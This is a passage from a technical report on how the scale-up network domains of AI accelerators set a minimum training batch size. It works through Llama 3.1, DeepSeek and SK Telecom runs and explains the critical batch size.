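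To save money on switches and optics, operators often give the upper tiers less bandwidth than the lower ones, which is known as oversubscription. Meta's technical report on Llama 3 describes a cluster of 24,000 GPUs divided into pods of 3,072. GPUs have full bandwidth within a pod, but the network between pods is oversubscribed 7 to 1. If every GPU sent data out of its pod at once, each would get about 7 GB/s instead of 50.

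This doesn't slow gradient summing much if the GPUs do it in stages. In the Llama 3 layout from the previous section, each GPU sends 13 GB of data-parallel traffic per step, which would take 1.8 seconds at 7 GB/s. But a copy of the model occupies 128 GPUs, so a pod holds 24 copies, and the GPUs can first sum the gradients of those copies within the pod. Each GPU then holds the pod's total for only a twenty-fourth of its gradients, so it sends less than 0.5 GB to other pods, which takes about 0.06 seconds. Xu and colleagues describe the same method for summing within scale-up domains before using the scale-out network.

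An all-to-all can't save bandwidth this way, because it doesn't sum any data. Oversubscription therefore slows training most when expert parallelism extends across the whole cluster.

### Current and planned systems

The table lists the main scale-up domains, using manufacturers' specifications. Bandwidth is given for one direction, which is half the combined figure that vendors often quote. Speeds are for dense arithmetic, without the doubling that some vendors advertise for matrices in which half the numbers are zero. The speed and memory figures for Google's TPU7x and for the Ascend 910C, the chip in Huawei's CloudMatrix384, come from Xu and colleagues. The bandwidth for Rubin Ultra, NVIDIA's successor to Rubin, comes from *Nvidia*, a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026).

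| System | Accelerators per domain | GB/s per accelerator, each way | Peak 16-bit PFLOP/s per domain | Memory per domain (TB) | Layout | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 server | 8 | 450 | 7.9 | 0.64 | Switched | Shipping |
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 900 | 180 | 13.4 | Switched | Shipping |
| NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 900 | 180 | 20 | Switched | Shipping |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 1,500 | 288 | 20.7 | Switched | Shipping |
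| NVIDIA Rubin Ultra NVL144 | 144 | 1,800 | – | – | Switched | Planned for 2027, reportedly delayed |
| NVIDIA Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 576 | – | – | – | Switched, two tiers | Announced |
| NVIDIA Feynman NVL1152 | 1,152 | – | – | – | Switched, several racks | Planned for 2028 or later |
| Google TPU7x pod | 9,216 | 600 | 21,300 | 1,900 | 3D torus | Shipping |
| AWS Trainium2 UltraServer | 64 | 640 | 43 | 6 | 3D torus | Shipping |
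| AWS Trainium3 UltraServer | 144 | About 1,200 | 97 | 20.7 | Switched | Shipping |
| AMD Helios | 72 | 1,800 | 1,400 (8-bit) | 31 | Switched | Announced for 2026 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix384 | 384 | 392 | 300 | 49 | Switched, two tiers | Shipping |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | About 1,000 | 8,000 (8-bit) | 1,152 | Mesh and switches | Announced for late 2026 |

Dashes mark figures that are still undetermined. The two 8-bit speeds aren't comparable with the rest of the column, because a chip's 16-bit speed can range from half its 8-bit speed to less than a quarter of it.

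A domain with many more accelerators doesn't necessarily have much more compute. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 has more than five times as many chips as a Vera Rubin rack but only about 4% more peak speed. AWS connected Trainium2 chips in a torus but uses switches for Trainium3, which makes sense if customers train mixture-of-experts models that depend on all-to-all exchanges.

NVIDIA's product names are an unreliable guide to domain size because the number in them has had two meanings. A GPU package, which people normally just call a GPU, can contain several silicon dies. In 2025 NVIDIA began counting dies instead of packages. SemiAnalysis pointed out at the time that the first Vera Rubin rack would be called NVL144 even though it had 72 packages, like its predecessor. NVIDIA later went back to counting packages and added an editor's note to an older blog post saying that Vera Rubin NVL144 was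 now Vera Rubin NVL72. NVL144 now refers to a different rack, which has 144 packages.

The meaning of "NVL576" has changed in the same way. According to heise online's *Kyber Rack*, the name referred in 2025 to a rack of 144 packages with four dies each. Since March 2026, according to The Decoder, it has referred to eight racks of 72 packages, or four times as many GPU packages. Schilling reports in *Probleme beim Packaging* that NVIDIA has since cancelled the four-die version of Rubin Ultra. Estimating domain size from an article that mentions "NVL144" or "NVL576" therefore requires knowing the article's date.

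### Whether networks keep up with chips

The ratio C/W from the previous section rises when chips improve faster than networks. The table gives this ratio for successive NVIDIA GPUs, calculated with their scale-out bandwidth.

| GPU | Scale-out GB/s, each way | FLOP per byte, 16-bit | FLOP per byte, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 50 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| B200, in an eight-GPU server | 50 | 45,000 | 90,000 |
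| B300, in a GB300 NVL72 | 100 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Rubin, in a Vera Rubin NVL72 | 200 | 20,000 | 87,500 |

The 200 GB/s figure for Rubin comes from a technical analysis, *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), which gives 1.6 terabits per second between GPUs in different racks. NVIDIA lists the equivalent of 225 GB/s. The extra 25 GB/s probably comes from the rack's BlueField adapters, which mostly handle storage and management traffic.

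In 16-bit arithmetic, the ratio of compute to scale-out bandwidth rose with the B200, then returned to the H100's level after two doublings of bandwidth. In 8-bit arithmetic, Rubin's ratio is more than twice the H100's. Developers have been moving to shorter number formats, and a team that trained in 16-bit on H100s and switches to 8-bit on Rubin goes from 20,000 to 87,500 FLOP per byte. Sending 8-bit numbers over the network as well would halve the traffic, but many runs still exchange gradients in a longer format to preserve accuracy.

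The same pattern holds for NVLink. In 16-bit, the H100 needs about 2,200 FLOP per byte of NVLink traffic and Rubin about 2,700, but in 8-bit the figure rises from 4,400 for the H100 to 11,700 for Rubin. NVIDIA also lowered Rubin's NVLink speed after announcing it. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* reproduces an earlier specification of 3.6 TB/s per GPU, counting both directions, while NVIDIA now lists 3 TB/s.

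Google's link bandwidth has fallen further behind its chips' arithmetic speed. A TPU7x is five times as fast as a TPU v5p in 16-bit arithmetic, but the bandwidth along each axis of the grid has hardly changed. An exchange along one axis now needs about 11,500 FLOP per byte to keep the chip busy, up from 2,550.

Companies that sell network equipment sometimes describe a much larger gap. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, 2026), a presentation by the optics company Lightmatter, reports that GPU compute grew 2,358-fold in ten years while NVLink bandwidth grew 22-fold. The compute figure seems to compare the 16-bit speed of a 2016 GPU with Rubin's 4-bit inference speed. At 16-bit precision for both GPUs, compute grew about 190-fold, so NVLink fell behind by a factor of about 9 rather than more than 100.

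### What stops domains from growing

Copper cables are cheap and reliable, but they don't reach far at high speeds. Madhavan gives a reach of about 1 metre for copper and 1 kilometre for optical fibre. Lightmatter has an interest in that comparison, but Xu and colleagues agree that at 200 gigabits per second per lane, plain copper can't span the usual distance between racks. Longer copper links need extra chips to restore the signal, which add delay and consume power. A vendor that stays with copper therefore has to fit the whole domain into one rack or adjacent racks.

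That makes power and cooling the next limit. NVIDIA expects a 100-megawatt data center to hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which works out to 180 kilowatts for every 72. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the figure for Kyber, the rack design meant for 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs, at 600 kilowatts in 2025, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*. Liquid cooling has to remove all of that heat.

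The number of switch ports sets a separate limit on domain size. In the Kyber rack that Patel and colleagues describe, each of the 144 GPUs has 72 lanes of 200 gigabits per second, and each lane goes to a different one of 72 switch chips. Each switch has 144 ports, one for every GPU, so none is left for a 145th. Suppliers have considered joining two Kyber racks with copper to make a domain of 288 GPUs, but Patel and colleagues expect that design to need some oversubscription between the racks unless the switches get more ports.

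A second tier of switches lets a network connect more GPUs than one switch has ports. With 144-port switches, two tiers could serve up to 10,368 GPUs at full speed. But each lane then needs three switch ports instead of one: two on a leaf switch, facing the GPU and the spine, and one on a spine switch. Data also passes through up to three switches, which adds delay.

Links between the tiers have to be optical if they run between racks, and optical links are expensive at NVLink speeds. A Rubin Ultra GPU has 14.4 terabits per second of NVLink bandwidth each way. Carrying all of it to a second tier would take eighteen 800-gigabit optical links per GPU, while a Rubin GPU's scale-out bandwidth needs only two. Patel and colleagues conclude that the cost of pluggable optical modules made an earlier 576-GPU design based on the GB200 uneconomical. Optical cables also fail more often than short copper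 links, with rates up to a hundred times as high in reports cited by Xu and colleagues, and a larger domain has more links that can interrupt a run.

NVIDIA plans to use co-packaged optics, which put the conversion between electrical and optical signals next to the switch chip instead of in a separate module. Patel and colleagues expect them first in the 576-GPU Rubin Ultra system, in small numbers for testing, where they would connect racks that still use copper inside. They expect larger volumes with the 1,152-GPU system of the next generation, Feynman, but warn that the plan is likely to change. Despite the cost, Huawei's CloudMatrix384 already uses optical links throughout, which lets it spread 384 chips over many racks.

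Even the step from 72 to 144 GPUs has proved difficult. A Kyber rack replaces many of its cables with a midplane, a large circuit board that the compute and switch boards plug into. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that problems with this board had delayed Kyber to 2028. NVIDIA had also dropped a stopgap design after customers objected, according to *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026). NVIDIA responded that its roadmap had not changed (TechNews, *SemiAnalysis 再爆 Kyber 延後，輝達否認*, 2026). A week later, Huang repeated that the roadmap was intact but did not address the reported delay (Shilov, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, 2026).

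NVIDIA's denial leaves the dispute unresolved. *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (Tom's Hardware) lists the 144-GPU Kyber rack, which uses seventh-generation NVLink, for 2027. *NVIDIA Reveals Rubin HPC GPU With NVLink 7* (Lilly, 2026) reports that in November 2026 NVIDIA announced a scientific computing GPU that uses the same NVLink generation and is due by 2028, but the announcement gives little evidence about the rack. Until Kyber ships, forecasts for 2027 are safer if they assume NVIDIA domains of 72 GPUs and treat 144 as an optimistic case.

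### Open interconnect standards

NVLink and Google's interconnect are proprietary. Other companies are developing shared standards so that accelerators and switches from different manufacturers can work together. Xu and colleagues compare three of the main ones:

- **UALink**, from an industry consortium, defines how accelerators read and write one another's memory. The consortium published its first specification in April 2025, and a second version in April 2026 added the option for switches to sum data themselves.
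- **SUE** (Scale-Up Ethernet), which Broadcom contributed to the Open Compute Project in 2025, carries similar traffic over Ethernet links and switches.
- **ESUN** (Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking), an Open Compute Project specification from March 2026, covers only the lower layers, such as links, addresses and switches. SUE-T, a successor to SUE published in October 2026, can run on top of it.

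UALink and SUE each allow up to 1,024 accelerators in one domain. UALink's limit comes from its 10-bit addresses, and its specification also doesn't allow links between switches, so a domain can't grow by adding a second tier of switches. These limits are theoretical, and AMD's Helios, which uses UALink over Ethernet, has only 72 GPUs. Copper, ports, power and optics constrain open systems just as they constrain NVLink.

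The new formats also waste less bandwidth on small messages. To carry 256 bytes of data, RoCEv2, a common protocol for scale-out Ethernet, sends at least 334 bytes, an efficiency of 77%. SUE can reach about 92%. UALink packs data into 640-byte units, so a single 256-byte message uses 40% of a unit, but several messages can share the same unit. Training mostly moves large tensors, but expert parallelism sends each token separately, and a token's data can be spread over many small messages.

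## How domain size sets a minimum batch

A developer who adds accelerators to a run has to give all of them work in every step. The amount of text needed depends mainly on how many accelerators can work on the same sequence at once, so the size of the scale-up domain matters.

### Deriving the batch floor

Suppose a cluster has N accelerators and trains on sequences of s tokens. The developer splits each layer's matrices T ways (tensor parallelism) and each sequence K ways (context parallelism), so a group of T × K accelerators works on one sequence at a time. A pipeline of P stages needs P such groups. One copy of the model therefore occupies T · K · P accelerators, and the cluster has room for N / (T · K · P) copies. If each copy processes m microbatches per step, each a single sequence, then:

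**Batch = N / (T · K · P) × m × s**

The P stages of a copy can all work at the same time only if the pipeline contains at least P sequences. Setting m = P gives:

**Batch floor = N · s / (T · K)**

The number of pipeline stages cancels out, because doubling it halves the number of model copies that fit in the cluster but doubles the number of sequences each copy needs. Expert parallelism doesn't appear in the formula, because GPUs that share a set of experts normally process their own sequences and exchange tokens only in the expert layers.

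Tensor parallelism slows down badly when it extends beyond a scale-up domain, so the domain size usually limits T. If the tensor split fills the domain and there is no context split, N/T is the number of domains, and the minimum batch is one sequence per domain. With 8,192-token sequences, a thousand domains need about 8 million tokens per step, whether each domain has 8 GPUs or 72. Halving the sequence length would halve this token count, and using microbatches of two sequences would double it.

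At the minimum batch size, the pipeline is still partly idle while it fills and drains. The ZB-H2 schedule from *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (2024) can remove this idle time, but it needs at least 2P − 1 microbatches, which nearly doubles the minimum batch size.

Accepting more idle time allows a smaller batch but slows training considerably. A step of the simple schedule lasts P − 1 + m turns. Cutting m from 16 to 8 in a 16-stage pipeline shortens the step from 31 turns to 23. The cluster then processes half as many tokens in 74% of the time, so training on the same amount of text takes 48% longer.

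Removing the pipeline avoids this idle time but doesn't change the minimum batch. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an open model trained on H200 GPUs, recommends considering this when the batch is small and the GPUs have enough memory. Without a pipeline, each GPU has to store a share of every layer or gather it over the network. On 8-GPU H100 servers, one 8,192-token sequence per server comes to 1,024 tokens per GPU. Fully sharded data parallelism needs about 2,475 tokens per GPU at full speed and about 1,000 at 40% utilization, so 1,024 would leave almost no margin even at the lower utilization.

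### Llama 3.1 405B at its floor

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports using 8,192-token sequences for most of this model's training. With 16,384 H100s and 8-way tensor parallelism, the formula gives 16,384 × 8,192 / 8, or 16.8 million tokens. Meta's batch of 2,048 sequences contained exactly that many tokens. Each copy processed 16 sequences per step, one for each pipeline stage.

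Meta increased its batches to this size in stages. It began with batches of 4 million tokens in sequences of 4,096, doubled both the batch size and the sequence length after 252 million tokens of training, and doubled the batch size again to 16 million after 2.87 trillion tokens. Meta said it started with smaller batches to keep early training stable and increased them later to improve efficiency.

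For the final phase, Meta lengthened the sequences to 131,072 tokens. With tensor parallelism alone, this would have raised the minimum batch on 16,384 GPUs to 268 million tokens. Meta added 16-way context parallelism, which brought the minimum back down to 16.8 million, and again trained with a batch of that size.

Meta seems to have chosen its batch size first and then enlarged the cluster until the floor exactly matched it. It used the same 16.8-million-token batch on 8,192 GPUs, where the floor was 8.4 million tokens. When it doubled the number of GPUs, it kept the batch constant and halved the number of sequences per copy, which it says reduced utilization from 43% to 41%. Meta also modified its pipeline schedule so that it could run fewer microbatches than stages if a batch limit required it. It evidently expected larger clusters to hit such a limit.

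### Nesov's argument

Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI scaling, argued in late 2024 that small NVLink domains force large clusters to use batches so large that they hurt training. He reasons that pipeline parallelism only moves a sequence from one group of GPUs to the next, so it doesn't reduce how many sequences the cluster has in progress. Tensor parallelism reduces that number by putting more GPUs on each sequence, but it slows training too much when it extends beyond a scale-up domain. His main example is Llama 3.1 405B. Meta could easily have used a larger batch if that had been better, so he concludes that even the minimum batch was probably too large.

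He also points out that once the batch is at its minimum, adding GPUs doesn't make a step faster. Processing one 8,192-token sequence with this model takes about 2 × 10^16 FLOP, which eight H100s at 40% utilization complete in about 6 seconds. Adding servers increases the number of tokens per step, but each step still takes about 6 seconds.

His comparison of two hypothetical clusters shows how much this could matter:

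- **500,000 B200s in domains of 72** need about 7,000 sequences per step, or 57 million tokens with 8,192-token sequences. That is a little over three times Llama's batch.
- **1.2 million H100s in domains of 8**, which he counts as the same amount of compute, need about 150,000 sequences, or 1.2 billion tokens.

The larger domains account for a factor of 9 in this difference. The rest comes from the B200's higher speed, since a cluster with the same total compute needs fewer B200s. For a given amount of compute, the floor therefore depends on the compute per domain, not just the number of chips. A Trainium2 UltraServer has almost as many chips as a GB200 rack (64 versus 72) but less than a quarter of its peak 16-bit speed, so an equally powerful Trainium2 cluster would have a floor more than four times as high.

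The B200 figure assumes that 72 GPUs can usefully share each layer. On a GB200 rack, tensor parallelism requires each GPU's slice of a layer to be about 2,800 numbers wide at peak speed, or 1,100 at 40% utilization. Llama 3.1 405B's layers are about 53,000 wide inside, so a 72-way split would leave only 740 per GPU, and communication would take longer than the arithmetic. But Nesov estimates that a cluster with 80 times the compute of Meta's would train a dense model with about nine times as many parameters. If depth and width grew together, that model's layers would be about twice as wide, giving slices of about 1,500. A 72-way split could then work at a realistic 40% utilization, but only with a dense model of several trillion parameters.

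### Ways to get below the floor

The commenter 152334H replied that InfiniBand's bandwidth and latency don't pose a hard problem for large companies using the other kinds of parallelism. 152334H is right that a cluster can run this way, since Llama's pipeline and data-parallel traffic took up only a small part of each step, even at 50 GB/s per GPU. But neither pipeline nor data parallelism lowers the minimum batch size, so the reply doesn't address Nesov's argument unless 152334H was also including context parallelism.

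Context parallelism can also shrink the minimum batch, which partly contradicts Nesov's claim that only tensor parallelism can. Meta used it in its long-sequence phase to cut the minimum sixteenfold. Tensor parallelism already filled each 8-GPU server, so the context split had to cross the scale-out network. Meta gathered the keys and values before computing attention, without overlapping the transfer with computation. It reports that the delay was negligible because keys and values are much smaller than the rest of the attention data and attention arithmetic grows with the square of the sequence length.

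The transfer is harder to hide with shorter sequences, but a developer who needs a smaller batch can accept the delay if it is short compared with the time for the whole layer. Suppose two H100 servers share one of Llama's 8,192-token sequences. The model's keys and values are each 1,024 numbers wide, and tensor parallelism splits them among each server's eight GPUs. Each GPU therefore receives about 2 MB per layer in the forward pass, which takes 0.04 milliseconds at 50 GB/s, while the layer's arithmetic takes 3.3 milliseconds at peak speed. With eight servers per sequence, the transfer takes 0.07 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.8.

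By this estimate, Meta could have reduced its minimum batch from 16.8 million tokens to about 2 million while keeping the sequences short. The estimate leaves out fixed delays, which would noticeably lengthen transfers this short. Meta puts these delays at up to tens of microseconds per message on a large network. Exchanging gradients would also take up more of each step, because it takes about a quarter of a second and the step would shrink from 6 seconds to less than one. Meta used context parallelism only for its long sequences, so its results don't confirm that the method works as well on short ones.

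**Tensor parallelism across servers** is also possible, but the GPUs spend a much larger share of their time communicating. With eight-way tensor parallelism inside one server, the forward pass through a layer of Llama 3.1 405B takes 6.6 milliseconds of arithmetic and 2.1 of communication. Using sixteen GPUs in two servers would halve the arithmetic to 3.3 milliseconds. Each all-reduce would take about 1 millisecond over NVLink, plus 0.7 over the scale-out network if each server first sums its own data. With two all-reduces per layer, the layer's total time would fall from 8.7 milliseconds to 6.7.

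Spreading tensor parallelism over two servers halves the minimum batch, but twice as many GPUs finish the layer only 1.3 times as fast, so each GPU does about 35% less work per second. With 64 GPUs in eight servers, the layer would take 5.3 milliseconds, and each GPU would work at about a fifth of its original rate. Using two servers might sometimes be worthwhile, but it can't make up for the difference between domains of 8 and 72 GPUs.

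A developer may also be unable to use a domain's full nominal size. Nesov expected Amazon's cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips to benefit from domains of 64. 152334H doubted that a 64-way tensor split would perform well, because the chips are connected in a torus and their links have high latency. Nesov accepted that the benefit was uncertain. If only 32 chips can share a sequence, the cluster needs 12,500 sequences per step, the same as 100,000 H100s in servers of eight.

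He estimates that those 400,000 Trainium2 chips provide as much compute as 250,000 H100s, which would need a minimum batch of 31,250 sequences. Even if developers can use only half of Trainium2's scale-up domain, its minimum batch is much smaller than that of H100s with the same compute.

A torus can sum large tensors as fast as a switch, so the torus should matter less than the delay. An all-reduce around a single ring of 64 chips takes 126 rounds, compared with 14 for eight GPUs. Working along one axis at a time reduces this to 18 in a 4 × 4 × 4 torus, but each round still adds a fixed delay. Xu and colleagues define a domain's effective scale as the number of accelerators over which it can sustain the bandwidth and delay a workload requires. A forecaster should use that number for T, and it can be smaller than the number of chips in the product.

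### Batches that developers chose

Nesov's inference from Llama would be stronger if other large runs had also used batches close to their floors, but recent mixture-of-experts runs generally didn't. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a run without tensor parallelism on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower NVLink. The South Korean company SK Telecom also avoided tensor parallelism for the models described in its *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

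The table compares their main batch sizes with the minimum when each microbatch is one sequence. Each batch size is the number of sequences multiplied by the sequence length, so it can differ slightly from the rounded figure in the report.

| Run | Accelerators | T × K | Tokens per sequence | Floor (million tokens) | Batch (million tokens) | Batch ÷ floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, smaller cluster | 8,192 H100 | 8 × 1 | 8,192 | 8.4 | 16.8 | 2 |
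| Llama 3.1 405B, full cluster | 16,384 H100 | 8 × 1 | 8,192 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, long sequences | 16,384 H100 | 8 × 16 | 131,072 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800 | 1 × 1 | 4,096 | 8.4 | 62.9 | 7.5 |
| A.X K1, at first | 1,024 H200 | 1 × 1 | 4,096 | 4.2 | 67.1 | 16 |
| A.X K1, after expansion | 1,536 H200 | 1 × 1 | 4,096 | 6.3 | 75.5 | 12 |
| A.X K2 | 512 B200 | 1 × 1 | 4,096 | 2.1 | 67.1 | 32 |

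DeepSeek began with 3,072 sequences per step, or 12.6 million tokens, and increased this to 15,360 sequences over the first 469 billion tokens of training. Even the initial batch was 1.5 times the minimum. At the final batch size, each of the 128 16-stage pipelines processed 120 sequences per step.

Some of that excess kept the pipelines busy. DeepSeek's schedule, DualPipe, feeds microbatches into both ends of the pipeline and overlaps the forward pass of one with the backward pass of another. By DeepSeek's formula, each GPU in a 16-stage pipeline is still idle for 14 units of time per step, if the forward pass and the two halves of the backward pass each take one unit and overlapping them doesn't speed them up. Each microbatch takes 3 units, so the GPUs would be idle 4% of the time with 120 microbatches and 23% with 16.

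Keeping idle time to no more than 5% with this schedule would require about 47 million tokens per step, not far below DeepSeek's batch. At 10%, 22 million would be enough. The formula's minimum is therefore lenient, and the ratio of 7.5 overstates how far DeepSeek could have reduced its batch. Still, DeepSeek could have cut its batch by almost two-thirds with a modest loss of speed, so its hardware did not require 63 million tokens.

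SK Telecom reports that it based its batch for A.X K1 on a scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier training runs. The formula gives a recommended batch of 0.0694 × C^0.3644 tokens for a run of C FLOP, or 54 million tokens for the company's budget of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. SK Telecom then raised the batch to what it calls 64 million, because larger batches generally make mixture-of-experts training faster. After the cluster grew from 1,024 GPUs to 1,536, it raised the batch again to about 75 million, because the old batch of 16,384 sequences wouldn't have divided evenly among 96 pipelines. The new batch gave each pipeline 192 sequences. Hardware influenced the choice of batch, but the minimum batch was never above 6.3 million tokens.

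For A.X K2, SK Telecom used microbatches of four sequences, which ran faster than smaller ones. This raises the floor from 2.1 million tokens to 8.4 million and reduces the ratio in the table from 32 to 8. The company increased the batch gradually, starting at 2,048 sequences, which is exactly the floor for microbatches of four. The floor can therefore matter early in a run, when developers want small batches, even if the batch later grows far above it.

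Some other developers give a batch size but no GPU count. Reversing the formula shows how large a cluster each batch could keep busy:

**Largest cluster = batch × T · K / s**

- **Kimi K2.** The Chinese developer Moonshot AI trained this one-trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). *Dion3* (2026), a paper on optimizers, gives its batch as 67 million tokens and its layout as 16-way pipeline and 16-way expert parallelism in groups of 256 GPUs. With 4,096-token sequences and no tensor parallelism, this batch could fill 16,384 GPUs. *Dion3* assumes a cluster of 2,048 for its own calculations. *Kimi K2.5*, a reference page on the next version, quotes a similar layout that works on any multiple of 32 servers.
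- **DeepSeek-V4.** *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports maximum batches of 75.5 million tokens for the smaller Flash model and 94.4 million for Pro. At the initial sequence length of about 4,000 tokens, Pro's batch could fill about 23,000 GPUs without splitting sequences. DeepSeek later extended the sequences to a million tokens, so a batch of the same size would contain only about 90 of them. Keeping thousands of GPUs busy then requires context parallelism, and DeepSeek built a version of it for this model.
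- **LLM-jp-4.** The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller choice. Its mixture-of-experts model used 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens per step and later 2,048, or 4.2 million and then 8.4 million tokens. Without splitting sequences, those batches could fill only 1,024 and 2,048 GPUs.

### Where the floor binds

These runs weaken Nesov's claim that Llama's batch was probably too large. DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, yet DeepSeek chose a batch almost four times as large as Llama's, even though its cluster didn't require it. The models differ in too many ways for this to settle what would have been best for Llama, and a developer can choose a batch that wastes some data to train faster. How much data a batch wastes depends on the critical batch size, so using the smallest batch a cluster allows isn't by itself evidence of waste.

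Domain size affects sparse models differently because their experts are too narrow for tensor parallelism to be worthwhile. DeepSeek-V3's experts are 2,048 numbers wide, less than the NVLink test requires for even one GPU. In the layouts that DeepSeek and SK Telecom used, T is 1, so a larger domain wouldn't lower the floor. It would mainly speed up the traffic between experts. To lower the floor, developers would have to split sequences among the GPUs of a domain, using context parallelism or a tensor split for the attention layers only.

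There is some room to share each sequence among several GPUs. In DeepSeek-V3, 64 GPUs pool their tokens for each set of experts, so each expert receives an average of 8,192 tokens per microbatch. If eight GPUs shared each sequence, each expert would still receive about 1,000 tokens, well above the roughly 300 that an H100 needs to stay busy in 8-bit arithmetic.

Nesov's argument holds best for clusters much larger than any in the table. Suppose a developer is willing to use DeepSeek-V4-Pro's batch of 94.4 million tokens, with 4,096-token sequences. If the eight GPUs of a server share each sequence, the batch can occupy about 184,000 GPUs, more than enough for 100,000 H100s. To use all 500,000 of Nesov's B200s, the developer would need to split each sequence across about 22 GPUs, less than a third of a rack. Using all 1.2 million of his H100s would take about 52 GPUs per sequence, so the developer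 would have to spread each sequence over six or seven servers or accept a batch of more than 600 million tokens.

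## How large a batch can grow before it wastes data

Keeping a very large cluster busy may require a batch larger than the critical batch size, which would waste part of the data. The critical batch size depends largely on random error in the gradient.

### Gradient noise

The ideal gradient would average over all the text a model could learn from. A batch contains only a sample of that text, so its gradient differs from the ideal one by a random error, called gradient noise. As in an opinion poll, the error shrinks more slowly than the sample grows, so quadrupling the batch only halves the error.

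When batches are very small, the gradient noise is larger than the signal, so two random batches can give almost unrelated gradients. Doubling the batch size then helps about as much as taking twice as many steps. When batches are very large, any two give nearly the same gradient, so doubling the batch size doubles the arithmetic per step but barely changes the update.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out where one case turns into the other. Let G be the true gradient, Σ the covariance of the gradients of individual examples, and H the matrix that describes how the loss surface curves. If the optimizer takes a step of size ε along the gradient of a batch of B examples, the expected change in the loss is approximately:

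**−ε|G|² + ½ε² · (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)**

The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the penalty for overshooting, and the part of it that comes from noise shrinks as the batch grows. With the best choice of ε, the loss improves by:

**ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG)**

ΔL_max is the improvement per step that a noiseless gradient would give, and B_noise is the gradient noise scale. A batch equal to the noise scale achieves half of ΔL_max, a batch a tenth as large achieves 9%, and a batch ten times as large achieves 91%.

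### Trading data for steps

Suppose the noise scale stays the same throughout training. Each step then makes 1/(1 + B_noise/B) of the maximum progress, so a run needs 1 + B_noise/B times the minimum number of steps, S_min. Multiplying the number of steps by the batch size gives the amount of data. With B_crit in place of the noise scale:

- Steps needed: **S = S_min · (1 + B_crit/B)**
- Data needed: **D = D_min · (1 + B/B_crit)**

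The noise scale changes during real runs, so McCandlish and colleagues fit the curve relating training steps to data using runs with different batch sizes. They define the critical batch size, B_crit, as D_min/S_min, where D_min is the least data and S_min the fewest steps that could reach the same loss. A run at the critical batch size needs twice the minimum data and steps.

The table shows a run that needs at least 10 trillion tokens and has a critical batch size of 100 million. The last column is the share of delivered compute that counts as effective training compute.

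| Batch (million tokens) | Data needed (trillion tokens) | Steps | Effective share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 1,100,000 | 91% |
| 20 | 12 | 600,000 | 83% |
| 50 | 15 | 300,000 | 67% |
| 100 | 20 | 200,000 | 50% |
| 200 | 30 | 150,000 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 110 | 110,000 | 9% |

If the cluster grows in proportion to the batch, each step takes the same time, so training time is proportional to the number of steps. Raising the batch from 10 million to 20 million tokens takes twice as many GPUs and shortens training by 45%. Starting from 100 million tokens, the same 45% reduction requires a batch of a billion tokens and ten times as many GPUs.

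McCandlish and colleagues tested the formula on tasks from image classification to video games, and it fitted most runs well. The critical batch size ranged from 20 images for a simple image model to more than 10 million observations for agents playing Dota 2. The noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten. Their only language model was a small recurrent network, an older design than current models use.

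The noise scale seems a poor guide for current language models. Its derivation assumes plain gradient descent, while developers usually train with Adam or similar optimizers. The version researchers normally compute also assumes that the loss surface curves equally in all directions. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the noise scale with direct measurements of the critical batch size on two of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models and found it too low by several orders of magnitude. Although gradient noise explains why a limit exists, developers have to train with different batch sizes to find it.

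### Critical and optimal batch sizes

Researchers use "critical batch size" for different points on the curve. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the largest batch that needs at most 20% more steps, and so at most 20% more data, than perfect scaling. In the formula above, the overhead is 20% when B is one fifth of B_crit, so the critical batch size under this definition should be about a fifth of McCandlish's for the same run. Someone who confuses the two definitions can misestimate the wasted data by a factor of five.

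In practice, the ratio is below five because Zhang and colleagues measure overhead relative to a batch of 256 sequences instead of the theoretical minimum. By their published fits, McCandlish's figure is 2.9 times theirs for the smallest model and 4.4 times for the largest. The ratio approaches five as the critical batch size grows.

The optimal batch size, by contrast, is the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data, regardless of training time. Experiments contradict McCandlish's formula, which implies that the smallest possible batch is always best. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained a 610-million-parameter model on 12.1 billion tokens with eight batch sizes. The loss was lowest, at 2.563, with batches of about 0.5 million tokens. It was 2.579 with batches a quarter of that size, 2.592 with 2 million tokens, 2.637 with 4 million and 2.891 with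 16.5 million. They don't know why very small batches do worse, but suspect that some of Adam's settings need retuning at those sizes.

Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, proposes a formula that allows for an optimum:

**Loss = L₀ + a/N^α + b/B^β + c/S^γ**

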